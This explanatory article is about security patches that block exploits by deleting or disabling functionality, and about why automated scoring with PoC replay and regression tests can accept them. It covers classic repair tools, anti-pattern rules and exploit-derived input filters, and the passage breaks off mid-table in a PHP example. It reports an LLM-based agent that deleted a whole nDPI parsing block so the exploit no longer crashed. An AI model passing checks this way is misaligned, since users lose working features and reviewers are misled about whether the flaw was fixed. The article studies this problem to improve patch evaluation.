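# Security patches that block exploits by disabling functionality

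## How a security patch is scored, and what it means to disable functionality

A security patch is a change to a program's source code that removes a vulnerability, which is a flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives a similar definition. Most patches correct the faulty code. Some instead delete the feature that contains it, reject a whole class of inputs, or stop the program before it reaches that code. These patches block the attack, but they also prevent any legitimate use that depended on the same code.

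A reviewer who reads a patch that disables functionality has a fair chance of noticing what was lost. But scripts now score many patches, especially those written by language models, and a script usually checks only that the known attack no longer works and that the project's own tests still pass. If no test covers the disabled functionality, the patch can get full marks.

### Vulnerabilities, sanitizers and tests

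Many of the vulnerabilities in this field are memory errors in C and C++, languages in which a program can write past the end of an array and keep running. Fuzzing tools find large numbers of these errors by generating odd inputs, feeding them to the program and recording which ones cause trouble. An input that reproducibly crashes the program or demonstrates the attack is called a proof of concept (PoC). *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 920 real vulnerabilities, uses this term, while other sources use proof of vulnerability (PoV). A triggering input is any input that sets off the vulnerability in the unpatched program. The PoC is the triggering input that somebody happened to find, and it is seldom the only one. A benign input is one that does not set off the vulnerability.

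A memory error doesn't always cause a visible crash, so testers build the program with a sanitizer, which inserts extra checks and stops the program when one fails. According to its documentation, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, a popular sanitizer, detects errors such as accesses outside an array's bounds and uses of memory that the program has already released. At the first such error, the program prints a report and exits with a non-zero code, which a script can use to check whether the flaw was triggered.

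A regression test suite is the set of tests that a project already had before the fix. Each test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the developers expect. A PoC exploit has no expected result, so it shows what the program should not do without specifying what it should do instead. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK*, a survey of automated vulnerability repair, that exploits often come from fuzzing and are often difficult to translate into test cases.

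### The usual automatic check

With a patch, a PoC and a test suite to hand, the scoring script typically takes four steps:

1. Apply the patch to the source code of the vulnerable version.
2. Build the program with the sanitizer. A patch that does not compile fails.
3. Replay the PoC. If the vulnerability goes off again, the patch fails.
4. Run the project's existing tests. If the patch has broken one of them, it fails.

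*PatchIsland* (2026), which presents a repair system built on language models, describes essentially this procedure as the field's normal validation. The order of the steps varies. In the rules of AIxCC (2025), a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities, the functional tests come first. The organisers replay their own PoVs and those found by all the teams only after the deadline.

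Some designers add safeguards. In one of their settings, Shi and colleagues have the system under test produce its own PoC. They first confirm that this PoC crashes the unpatched program, because otherwise its failure to crash the patched one would not be evidence that the patch works. They also lock the test files against editing. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check that runs every PoC ten times, because some flaws, such as race conditions, are triggered only on some runs.

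*P2Patch* (2026) sorts each replay into reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A timeout, a failed build or a missing harness (the small program that passes the PoC to the code under test) counts as inconclusive. If a missing harness counted as blocked, a patch could get that result by deleting the harness. *P2Patch* counts a failing test against the patch only if a fresh run of the unpatched version indicates that the patch caused the failure, since some tests fail for unrelated reasons.

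These precautions make both verdicts more reliable, but a patch can still pass both without meeting the goal. Step 3 only checks what the patched program must not do, so the program passes whether it rejects the PoC with a clear error message, returns an empty result or exits immediately. Only step 4 checks what the program should do, and only for inputs that somebody thought to test. AIxCC defines a patch as a change that removes the vulnerability "while preserving the software's intended functionality". An automatic check relies on the test suite alone to judge whether that functionality is preserved.

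### A parser with ten record types

As an invented example, a program reads documents made up of records. Each record has a type from 0 to 9, a length, and that many bytes of data. Type 0 is a title, type 1 an image, and type 7 a label. The file format allows labels of up to 64 bytes and sets no such limit on images.

```c
int parse_record(struct doc *d, int type,
                 const char *data, size_t len)
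{
    switch (type) {
    case 0: return add_title(d, data, len);
    case 1: return add_image(d, data, len);
    /* cases 2 to 6 */
    case 7: {                      /* label */
        char buf[64];
        memcpy(buf, data, len);    /* len may exceed 64 */
        return add_label(d, buf, len);
    }
    /* cases 8 and 9 */
    default: return ERR_REFUSED;
    }
}
```

`memcpy` copies `len` bytes into a 64-byte buffer. The PoC is a 200-byte label, so the copy overwrites 136 bytes of memory past the end of the buffer, and the sanitizer stops the program.

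The correct fix adds one line, `if (len > sizeof buf) return ERR_REFUSED;`, just before the copy. Three other patches are just as short. One deletes `case 7`, so labels fall through to the default and the parser refuses them as an unknown type. Another puts `if (len > 64) return ERR_REFUSED;` at the top of the function, where it applies to every record, not only labels. The third puts `exit(0);` at the top, so the program ends at the first record.

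| Input | Unpatched program | Length check for labels | Label type deleted | Length check for all records | Exit at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-byte label (the PoC) | Sanitizer report | Refused | Refused | Refused | Program ends |
| 20-byte label | Parsed | Parsed | Refused | Parsed | Program ends |
| 5,000-byte image | Parsed | Parsed | Parsed | Refused | Program ends |
| 30-byte title | Parsed | Parsed | Parsed | Parsed | Program ends |

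All four patches pass step 3, and the top row gives no reason to prefer one over another. The result of step 4 depends on which of the lower rows the project tests. If its only test parses the title and looks for it in the document, the early exit fails, but the deleted label type and the blanket length check score as well as the correct fix. A test with a short label would catch the deletion, and a test with a large image would catch the blanket check. If the test checks only the program's exit code, even `exit(0)` passes, because zero is the code for success. Real test suites also miss patches like these.

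### Which losses count as disabling

The bad patches in the table look obvious only because the file format determines what the parser should accept. A definition has to make this requirement explicit, and it needs three sets of inputs.

The set *T* contains the triggering inputs, which here are all labels longer than 64 bytes. The set *H* contains the benign inputs that the program should handle, which here are labels of up to 64 bytes and all well-formed records of the other nine types. The set *R* contains the inputs that the program should reject, such as a record of type 12. *T* and *R* can overlap, and in the parser the over-long labels belong to both.

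A disabling patch stops the PoC by removing behaviour that the program should have. This means that the PoC no longer triggers the flaw, at least one input in *H* is no longer handled correctly, and the same change causes both. The last condition excludes unrelated mistakes. For example, a patch that adds the right check for labels but also breaks images with a typo in the image code is not a disabling patch, because the typo is not what stops the attack.

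*R* is needed because a change in behavior on a benign input is not always a loss of functionality. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) starts by calling a patch functionally divergent if the patched and unpatched programs behave differently on some benign input. This definition has the great advantage that a machine can look for such an input by running both versions. But "benign" here means only that the unpatched program produced no crash and no sanitizer report, so the input may still be invalid. Sarker and Lahiri found developers who deliberately made a program reject inputs that it had previously processed without crashing. If the old parser had accepted images of zero length, against the rules of the format, a patch that refuses them would diverge from the old program without disabling any functionality.

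Whether an input belongs in *H* or *R* depends on what the program is for. Running the code cannot determine this, so the answer has to come from a specification, documentation or the developers. The developers can also change the answer. If they decide that the format no longer needs labels, every label moves from *H* to *R*, and deleting `case 7` becomes a proper fix.

The definition of a disabling patch has to cover triggering inputs that the program should have handled, as well as the benign inputs in *H*. Suppose the format had allowed labels of up to 255 bytes. The PoC would then be a valid document that crashes the parser. The right repair would be a larger buffer, and the one-line check that rejects any label over 64 bytes would be a disabling patch, even though every input it rejects is a triggering input. Comparing the patched program with the unpatched one helps little here, since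 the unpatched one only crashes. A PoC+ test, which developers add with their fix, can show whether a patch disables functionality in this case, because it checks that the program behaves correctly on the formerly crashing input.

A program's behaviour also includes more than its output. The AIxCC rules give the example of a double free, an error in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice, and rule out deleting every call to `free` as a fix. A program patched that way might well produce the right output for every test document, but it would never release the memory that those calls used to free.

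### Two separate questions

A patch can disable functionality and still leave the flaw in place. Removing the flaw and preserving the function are independent, so a patch to the parser could do both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Function kept | Function lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw gone** | Refuse labels over 64 bytes | Delete the label type; refuse all records over 64 bytes; exit at the start |
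| **Flaw still reachable** | Refuse labels over 128 bytes | Refuse all records over 128 bytes |

Both patches in the bottom row stop the 200-byte PoC, but an attacker can still overrun the buffer with a shorter label of 100 bytes. The left patch is only an incomplete fix, while the right one is also a disabling patch because the parser now refuses the 5,000-byte image. Removing code can also disable functionality and leave the flaw exploitable if the program has a second route to it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes more generally that a patch may pass every replay-based check while the defect stays reachable along another path.

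*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) draws nearly the same grid for software repair in general. It divides a program's inputs into those on which the program misbehaves and those on which it behaves correctly. It calls the fault incomplete fixing when a patch repairs only some of the first group, and regression introduction when a patch breaks any of the second. A patch can have either fault alone, and the paper has a separate name for patches with both.

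In the notation of the parser, let *F* be the triggering inputs in *T* that no longer set off the flaw after the patch, and let *L* be the benign inputs in *H* that the patched program no longer handles. The flaw is gone when *F* = *T*, and the patch preserves the function when *L* is empty. The usual automatic check establishes only that the PoC is in *F* and that the tests have not exposed any input in *L*.

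### Plausible and correct patches

A patch is plausible if it passes the automatic checks in use, and correct if it removes the flaw and keeps the intended behaviour. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) already used this distinction, defining a plausible patch as one that produces correct outputs for all inputs in the test suite. Such a patch may still fail on other inputs. *PatchIsland* gives the removal of a critical function as an example of a patch that is plausible but incorrect.

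Whether a patch is plausible depends on the checks used. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch may be plausible under a benchmark's suite and fail a broader one. Authors also define the word differently. Sarker and Lahiri call a patch plausible only if it stops the crash and matches the unpatched program on every benign input examined, so the blanket length check would no longer count as plausible once someone tested it on a large benign image.

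Correctness can also be defined strictly or loosely. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands* (2025) counts a patch as correct only if it is semantically equivalent to the developers' own fix, which is probably too strict. A developer might refuse an over-long label, or might cut it to 64 bytes and keep it. If the format does not specify which, both repairs are reasonable, even though they behave differently on the PoC itself. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a reference patch as evidence of what the program should do, some of which may reflect its author's incidental choices. They consider a patch correct if it satisfies the intended behaviour over the program's whole operating domain. No finite number of passing tests can prove that, but one failure, such as refusing a 20-byte label, is enough to show that a patch is incorrect.

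## Removing the vulnerable feature or operation

A program cannot go wrong in code that it never runs, so the bluntest way to stop an exploit is to take the faulty code out. Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, define a code-removal patch as one that removes functionality by deleting code or by skipping it. The loss can range from one operation to a whole feature. The record parser above, where an over-long label overruns a 64-byte buffer, allows at least four grades:

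- Delete one statement, the `memcpy`. The parser still accepts labels but fills them with whatever the buffer happened to hold. For a 200-byte label, `add_label` may now read past the end of the buffer, so this smallest deletion might not even satisfy the sanitizer.
- Make the branch unreachable, for instance by putting `return ERR_REFUSED;` on the first line of `case 7`. The code stays in the file and never runs.
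- Delete the block, that is, all of `case 7`.
- Unregister the feature. Many programs keep a table of the formats, commands or protocols that they support. Without its entry for this document format, the program would never call `parse_record`, and all ten record types would go.

Making the branch unreachable has the same effect as deleting the block, since the parser refuses every label either way. But a patch that only inserts a `return` contains no deleted lines, so reviewers have to check what the patched program no longer does to recognise the removal.

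### What GenProg, RSRepair and AE produced

Researchers found many such patches long before language models wrote any. GenProg, RSRepair and AE, three systems from the early 2010s, repaired C programs by generate-and-validate. They made small edits to a program, ran its test suite after each one, and kept an edit if every test passed. At least one test failed before the repair because of the bug, and it served the same purpose as a PoC. The bugs were of all kinds, not only vulnerabilities.

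GenProg could insert a statement copied from elsewhere in the program, replace a statement with such a copy, or delete a statement. It searched by genetic programming, which scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes and builds new candidates from the best ones. RSRepair tried similar edits at random, while AE went through them in a fixed order and skipped those it could show to be equivalent. For most of the bugs, the unpatched program already passed all but one test, so the score could not reflect partial progress toward a fix. Qi and colleagues point out that the genetic search then easily turns into a random one.

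On a benchmark of 105 bugs, GenProg was reported to have fixed 55, AE 54, and RSRepair all 24 that it attempted. When Qi and colleagues reran the patches in 2015, most failed the tests they had supposedly passed. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the program's exit code. For PHP, the harness used the patched PHP interpreter to run the test script itself and ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so a patch that broke the interpreter badly enough could pass.

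| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Bugs reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |

The last row counts patches that have the same effect as deleting a single statement or block, or inserting a single `return` or `exit`, though many looked more complicated. They make up 163 of the 181 plausible patches, even after Qi and colleagues excluded those that passed only because of the broken scripts. Usually, one test exercised a bug in a feature that no other test covered, so the system deleted the functionality that test exercised, removing some or all of the feature.

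Some patches did more harm than removing a feature. One libtiff bug was a faulty integer overflow check that stopped the program when it shouldn't have. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened an old vulnerability that let remote attackers run arbitrary code. Other patches left programs unable to decompress non-zero files or to set elements of an associative array to integers. Some removed the code that initialised a variable, and passed the tests only because the value left in memory happened to work.

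Better tests eliminated the wrong patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong GenProg patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After one more round of added tests, it found none, probably because its edits could not express a correct fix for most of these bugs.

### Kali and its Java version

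If the successes of three elaborate systems came down to deletion, a tool that did nothing else ought to match them. Qi and colleagues built one, called Kali, which works as follows:

1. It ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be involved in the bug, and keeps the top 500, whichever files they are in.
2. For each `if` among them, it tries forcing the condition to true and then to false, so that one branch always runs and the other never does.
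3. It then tries inserting a `return` before each statement. In a function that returns a pointer it returns `NULL`, and in one that returns an integer it tries both 0 and -1.
4. Last, it tries deleting each statement, along with anything nested inside.
5. It rebuilds the program after every edit, runs the test suite, and accepts the patch if all the outputs are correct.

For each bug that a system plausibly patched, Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches, while the older systems appear to have had tens of thousands. Kali usually found its patch within tens of minutes. It produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for 3, and both counts were at least as high as those of any older system.

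One of Kali's correct patches is for PHP's `substr_compare`, a function that compares parts of two strings. Kali appended `&& !(1)` to a condition so that the code under it could never run. The developers had deleted the whole `if` statement, which has the same effect. However, Long and Rinard (2016) note in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes of functionality. Among the remaining 69, Kali and AE each have two correct patches, and GenProg and RSRepair each have one.

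Kali is more useful for finding gaps in a test suite than as a serious repair tool, which nobody intended it to be. If the tests still pass without a piece of code, they evidently do not check what it does. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) used a Java version, jKali, in this way on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. The bugs came from four projects with some 12,000 tests between them. jKali found plausible patches for 22. The researchers compared these by hand with the developers' fixes and judged 18 wrong and one right, but lacked the expertise to judge the other three. They call a bug under-specified when few tests reach the relevant behaviour and those that do check little of it. A deletion that passes the tests strongly suggests this but does not prove it, since in the one correct case removing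 a statement was the right fix.

How often deletion works depends heavily on which bugs are chosen. Ginelli and colleagues ran jKali on 1,918 failed builds from real Java projects, each with exactly one failing or crashing test, and it found a passing patch for only 52 (2.7%). Earlier studies had reported rates from about 9% to 36%, probably because their benchmarks were small or selected. Two of the 52 builds had a correct patch. In 24 builds the tests were too weak, and in the rest individual tests were at fault, some because they expected the wrong behaviour or failed only intermittently.

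The deletion disabled the test in six builds. One test checked an object's `priority` field only if the object had one. jKali deleted the line that added the field, so the check never ran and the test passed. A patch can therefore remove a feature without failing the test for that feature.

### Why a deletion is easy to find

There are only a few ways to disable a given statement, and none requires knowing what the statement is for. A correct fix, however, usually has to contain something specific. In the parser, it has to include a comparison with 64 in the right place, and using 63 or 128 instead would be incorrect.

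Long and Rinard measured how rare correct patches are compared with wrong ones that pass the tests in SPR and Prophet, two later systems that repair programs largely by adding and changing conditions. For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the sets of candidate edits they examined contained a correct patch, and for 15 of the remaining 24 there was never more than one. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. For PHP, whose test suite had at least ten times as many tests as any other program's, they were only tens of times as common. Giving the systems more kinds of edit often made them find fewer correct patches, because they reached a wrong patch that passed the tests before a correct one.

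These figures cover all wrong patches, not only deletions. But a system that can add any condition can add one that is always false, as SPR often did.

Whether deleting code stops a crash also depends on the kind of failure. In the builds Ginelli and colleagues studied, jKali could stop 9 of 124 crashes from null pointers but only 1 of 241 from `IllegalStateException`, the error Java raises when a program calls a method at the wrong time. In the null-pointer crashes, the program used an object that wasn't there, and jKali could delete the use. A call at the wrong time usually has to be replaced with a different call, and jKali can't do that by deleting code.

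Memory errors look more like the null pointers, because deleting the code that writes past the end of a buffer stops the write. Also, unlike most failing tests, a PoC has no expected output for the patch to match. For both reasons, the 2.7% found for Java builds probably underestimates how often a deletion would stop a memory-safety exploit.

### Forbidding the edits

If so many wrong patches have the same few shapes, a repair system could simply refuse to make them. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, proposed this after reading through the patches of GenProg and SPR by hand. Of GenProg's plausible but wrong patches, 28% deleted an `if` statement. Of SPR's, 39% inserted a condition that could never hold. They drew up seven forbidden edits, which they call anti-patterns:

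| Forbidden edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Deleting a `return`, an `exit`, an assertion or a call to an error function | Removing the `exit` that follows the message "Not a PPM file" (libtiff) |
| Deleting an `if`, a `switch` or a loop | Removing the whole `if` that checks whether a call succeeded (PHP) |
| Deleting the only statement in a block | Removing `ret = 1`, which signals failure (libtiff) |
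| Deleting an assignment to a variable that a later `if` tests | Removing the line that stores the result of an estimate (libtiff) |
| Deleting the update of a loop counter | Removing `x++` from a loop that depends on `x` |
| Inserting a `return` or `goto` anywhere but at the end of a block | Returning just before a call that would report an error (PHP) |
| Inserting a condition that is always true or always false | Appending `&& !(1)` (the web server lighttpd) |

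Tan and colleagues added these rules to GenProg and SPR and tested both on 86 real bugs from 12 programs. The resulting patches removed less functionality and more often changed the right line or function. In most cases the systems also finished sooner because they had fewer edits to try. A Java follow-up, *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* (2020), reports that the rules cut the number of plausible patches for 14 bugs from 67 to 29 and the average repair time by 22.6%. Fewer plausible patches are easier to review, but the drop does not show that the remaining 29 were correct.

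The rules also forbid some correct patches. Tan and colleagues found the forbidden patterns in almost none of the correct patches they read, except those for one PHP bug and one Python bug. GenProg had correct patches for only two bugs, also one in PHP and one in Python. The right fix for both was to delete an `if` statement, so the ban on deleting control statements very likely blocks all of GenProg's correct patches. Ginelli and colleagues found that human developers also fix bugs by removing code. They did so in 6 of the 52 builds that jKali could patch, and three of those fixes reverted an earlier change.

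The ban on early returns fits security work especially badly. The parser's correct one-line length check is a conditional return placed before the dangerous operation. It has the same form as the PHP patch in the table, which returns just before an error report. A rule about the shape of an edit cannot separate the length check, which protects a buffer, from the PHP patch, which hides a mistake, because they differ in what their conditions mean. Tan and colleagues offered the anti-patterns only as a way to get more useful hints for developers, not as a test of correctness, so a scorer who rejected every patch with one of these shapes would be using them for something they were not meant to do.

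### A deleted block in nDPI

Current agents have far more freedom than GenProg because they can read the whole project and write new code. They don't need to fall back on deletion, but some still do. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li et al., 2026), a benchmark for agents that patch C and C++ vulnerabilities, describes a case in nDPI, a library that identifies the protocols in network traffic. The flaw was a buffer overflow in code that extracts metadata from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. Buttercup, an agent built by the security company Trail of Bits and running on GPT-5.6 Sol, deleted the entire block that extracts the metadata. The PoC no longer caused a crash because the copy operations that overran the buffer were gone.

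This is the same kind of fix as deleting `case 7`, on a larger scale. The removed block also ran on ordinary, well-formed connections, so a tool that relied on the metadata would no longer get any of it.

Deletion doesn't seem to be the main way strong agents fail. Of the 81 patches by OpenAI's Codex that stopped the PoC but failed the benchmark's fuller evaluation, 41 were local checks too narrow to cover the whole flaw. Shen and colleagues still list deletion as a recurring pattern, but add that it is sometimes acceptable.

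### Deletions that are correct

Their example of an acceptable deletion is the second `free` in a double-free bug. The extra call does no useful work, so nothing is lost when it goes. One does have to delete the right call, though. The following function is an invented example:

```c
int load(struct source *s, size_t n)
{
    int err = 0;
    char *p = malloc(n);
    if (p == NULL) return -1;
    if (read_into(p, s, n) < 0) {
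        err = -1;
        free(p);            /* A */
    } else {
        process(p, n);
    }
    free(p);                /* B */
    return err;
}
```

If `read_into` fails, the program releases `p` at A and again at B. The sanitizer stops the program at B, so a hurried reader would delete that line. The PoC then runs cleanly, but successful loads never release their memory. Both patches remove one line and pass the PoC replay, but only deleting A is correct, because each path then releases `p` exactly once.

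Removing an operation to block an exploit can introduce another bug. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues, describes a patch for systemd, the Linux service manager, that caused a memory leak by removing a call to the project's memory-release function, `mfree`.

Much larger deletions can also be correct. The organisers of AIxCC wrote most of the competition's vulnerabilities, and a few were backdoors, pieces of code that exist only to let an attacker in. Zhang and colleagues list three, in curl, systemd and Apache Commons Compress, each labelled with a "flag" string as in hacking contests. These "simply need deletion", and a patch can remove the whole block because no legitimate user depended on it. The labels make them easier to recognise. Nobody in the competition managed to patch another backdoor, which was hidden in obfuscated code in the Java library Apache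 POI.

The size of a deletion is a poor guide to whether it is right. A deletion is destructive if the removed code was needed in any run that did not trigger the flaw. In the terms used for the parser, this means that some input in *H*, the set that the program should handle, needed the missing code. The nDPI block was needed whenever it read a normal connection, and call B was needed for every successful load. Call A and the backdoors were never needed in such runs.

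Safety checks need a little more care because they are meant for inputs in *R*, which the program should reject. The overflow check in libtiff was faulty, but it stopped malicious files, as intended. It had no benefit for valid files, so someone who deleted it and tested only valid files would have seen an improvement.

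## Rejecting a whole class of inputs

A patch can also leave the vulnerable code in place and reject the inputs that would trigger the flaw. In the record parser, the length check for labels does this correctly, but the length check for all records does it badly. Both checks compare a length to a limit and return an error if it fails, so they differ only in which inputs they reject.

### Too narrow, exact or too broad

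As before, *T* is the set of triggering inputs and *R* is the set of inputs that the program should reject. Let *N* be the inputs that a patch newly refuses, so the patched program turns them away, while the unpatched one either processed them or crashed. If a patch does nothing except refuse inputs, two comparisons decide whether it is correct:

- If some input in *T* is outside *N*, the patch is an incomplete fix, because that input still sets off the flaw.
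- If some input in *N* is outside *R*, the patch is a disabling patch, because the program now refuses something that it should handle.

A correct patch of this kind therefore satisfies *T* ⊆ *N* ⊆ *R*. It may refuse more than the triggering inputs, as long as the extra ones are invalid. But if even one triggering input is valid, as the 200-byte label would be if the format allowed 255 bytes, no *N* satisfies both conditions.

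Suppose, as an invented example, that a program reads messages that start with a 16-bit length and copies the rest into a 512-byte buffer:

```c
uint16_t n = read_u16(msg);      /* 0 to 65,535 */
char buf[512];
memcpy(buf, msg + 2, n);
```

The format allows at most 512 bytes of data, so 513 of the 65,536 possible lengths are valid (0 to 512) and the other 65,023 overrun the buffer. The PoC has a length of 4,096. Each of these checks, placed before the copy, stops it:

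| Refuse the message if | Lengths refused | Dangerous lengths let through | Valid lengths refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n == 4096` | 1 | 65,022 | 0 |
| `n > 1024` | 64,511 | 512 | 0 |
| `n > 512` | 65,023 | 0 | 0 |
| `n >= 512` | 65,024 | 0 | 1 |
| `n > 256` | 65,279 | 0 | 256 |

The check at 1,024 blocks 99.2% of the dangerous lengths, but an attacker can choose one of the remaining 512. The harm from a check that is too broad depends on what people send. If real messages rarely exceed 200 bytes, the check at 256 might go unnoticed for years, even though it rejects half of the valid lengths. A test with a 300-byte message would catch that error, but catching `n >= 512` requires a test with a message of exactly 512 bytes.

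A check can also look exact and still be too narrow. If the programmer reads the length as a signed 16-bit number, every value from 32,768 upwards becomes negative, so a check that rejects `n > 512` accepts it. A check on the wrong quantity can be too narrow and too broad at once. If a file holds many messages and the patch rejects files over 1,024 bytes, it rejects a file with ten ordinary messages but accepts a file with one 600-byte message.

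### A negated condition in OpenSC

Sarker and Lahiri describe a much broader refusal in OpenSC, a set of tools and libraries for smart cards. The vulnerability, which the benchmark lists as `arvo_45552`, is an out-of-bounds write in a function called `new_file`. In simplified form, the code is:

```c
if (map_str2int(name, &df_type))   /* non-zero means failure */
    return NULL;
profile->df[df_type] = file;
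```

`map_str2int` turns a name into a number, which the program then uses as an index into the array `profile->df`. The function returns zero when it succeeds, but it can succeed even when the number is too large for the array, and the program never compares the number with the array's size. The developers' patch adds that comparison, so the program rejects oversized numbers and still creates a file for every valid name.

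The incorrect patch also adds a comparison but makes two mistakes. First, it negates the result of `map_str2int`, so the function returns `NULL` whenever the conversion succeeds. The conversion succeeds for the PoC, so the program rejects it before checking its index. The program also rejects every valid name and never creates the file. Second, the new comparison uses the number of file types minus one as its limit, which excludes the last valid type. The negation hides this off-by-one error. If a developer corrected only the negation, the patch would still reject one valid type.

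In the notation above, *N* contains all of *T* and every valid name. The patch nevertheless compiles, stops the PoC and passes the project's tests, none of which check that a valid name produces a file. The negation also means that names that fail to convert no longer cause an immediate return, although the old check was meant to stop only those names.

This example is weak evidence about what repair agents do, because the OpenSC patch probably came from mutating the developers' fix. Sarker and Lahiri produced their incorrect patches that way, and their mutations included negating conditions and shifting limits by one, both of which appear in this patch. The example is still good evidence about the checks, because they accepted a patch that made the repaired function reject every valid input.

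### Automatic input filters

Security researchers were trying to block malicious inputs without blocking legitimate ones long before language models wrote patches. In the mid-2000s, they were mainly concerned with worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine through a vulnerability. A worm can spread faster than people can write and install a patch, but an automatic filter could protect a machine in the meantime by dropping the worm's messages before the vulnerable program processed them.

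Such a filter is useless if it also blocks ordinary users. Newsome's *Vulnerability Specific Execution Filtering for Exploit Prevention on Commodity Software* requires a defence to have no undesirable side effects on normal execution. It should rarely block legitimate requests, and it should stop attacks that change form each time. A filter that falls short makes one of the two errors described earlier: a false positive, when it drops a harmless message, or a false negative, when it lets an attack through.

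Some earlier systems looked for suspicious patterns in network traffic. *Vigilante* (2008) points out that this approach makes it hard to guarantee anything about the rate of false positives or false negatives, because the traffic contains no information about the vulnerability. An attacker could deliberately cause false positives by sending suspicious messages that contain strings common in normal traffic. A filter that learned to block those strings would also block normal users.

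Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, in *Vigilante*, derived the filter from the vulnerable program itself. The general method works like this:

1. Run the program on a known exploit and track which values depend on the message.
2. Whenever the program branches on such a value, record the condition that decided the branch.
3. Stop when the flaw goes off, and join all the recorded conditions with "and".
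4. Drop any later message that satisfies the result.

To apply this to the 512-byte buffer, suppose that each message also has a type and a flag for compression, and that the program copies the data one byte at a time with `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)`. The exploit has type 3, no compression and a length of 4,096. The first two branches give the conditions "type = 3" and "not compressed". The loop then gives 0 < *n*, 1 < *n* and so on. When `i` reaches 512, the program has just established that 512 < *n*, and it writes its first byte outside the buffer. All the loop conditions together reduce to *n* > 512, so the filter is:

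type = 3 and not compressed and *n* > 512

Every message that satisfies these conditions takes the same path to the same overrun, so the filter has no false positives, and *N* is inside *T*. But *N* may be much smaller than *T*. If the program decompresses some messages and copies them into the same buffer, an attacker can get past the filter by setting the compression flag. The filter's coverage also depends on where the recording stops. If it continued to the end of the loop, the last condition would be that 4,096 is not less than *n*. The filter would then block only messages of exactly 4,096 bytes, and an attacker could get past it by adding one byte.

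Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues reported that their filters had no false positives and blocked every worm that took the same execution path to gain control as the original attack. In experiments, their system contained three real worms, Slammer, CodeRed and Blaster, without blocking innocent traffic.

Attackers could still reach the flaw by another path. *Bouncer*, by Costa, Castro and colleagues, was designed to make the filters more general while letting programs keep running correctly under attack. It removes conditions that are unnecessary for reaching the flaw, using program slicing, which finds the parts of a program that can affect a chosen point. It also summarises common library functions as short conditions on their input, so the filter doesn't depend on the exact path through them. In the example, if the type turned out not to matter, the filter could drop "type = 3" and cover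 more attacks. Removing a condition always makes *N* larger or leaves it unchanged, so the analysis has to be right that the condition was unnecessary. If it removed "*n* > 512" by mistake, the filter would refuse every uncompressed message.

Researchers have also generated filters by analysing the code itself, without starting from an exploit. Their filters for integer overflows that affect memory allocations and copies are guaranteed to block every input that triggers an overflow, but could in principle block harmless inputs too. The analysis produced filters for 56 of 58 allocation and copy sites in five applications, including the media player VLC and the image editor GIMP. The filters had no false positives on 62,895 real-world inputs. If those inputs were a random sample of normal use, the true false-positive rate would be below about 1 in 21,000 with 95% confidence. This is strong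 evidence about common files, but weaker evidence about rare, valid ones.

In this literature, a false positive is a refused message that would not have exploited the vulnerability, so a filter with no false positives can still refuse valid inputs that happen to trigger it. Refusing them is reasonable for a temporary filter, because the program would otherwise crash or let an attacker in, but a permanent repair should make valid inputs work.

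### PHP's `range()` function

A bug in PHP, a programming language used mainly for websites, shows the difference. PHP's `range()` returns a list of evenly spaced values, so `range(1, 3)` gives 1, 2 and 3, and `range('a', 'c')` gives the three letters. The call `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the interpreter. The PHP 8.3.3 release notes, as Linux Compatible reproduces them, list the fix for this segmentation fault under issue 13094.

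The call is unusual but valid. PHP programs routinely receive numbers as strings, for example from web forms, and PHP often converts strings to numbers when it needs numbers. According to PHP.Watch, `range()` returns floats (numbers with a fractional part) if either end of the range or the step is a float. The call should therefore count down from 9.9 in steps of one and stop before passing zero.

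To choose between numbers and characters, `range()` first gives each argument a type code. An integer gets 4, a float 5 and an ordinary string such as `'a'` 6. A string with a single digit is ambiguous, because `'5'` could mean the number or the character. The function marks these strings with 7, the code for arrays, according to the comments in Debian's *array.c*, a copy of the PHP source file. The ambiguity matters because of new rules for PHP 8.3, for which Banyard (2023), in *Define proper semantics for range() function*, proposed that `range("9", "A")` should return characters. Previously, PHP converted `"A"` to zero and counted down from 9.

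If either code was 6 or more, the vulnerable version added the two codes and compared the sum with 12, which is twice the code for a string. If the sum was smaller, it concluded that one argument was not a string and treated both as numbers. Otherwise, it treated both as strings. The possible combinations are:

| Arguments | Codes | Sum | Vulnerable version | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
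| Integer and letter | 4 + 6 | 10 | Numbers | Numbers |
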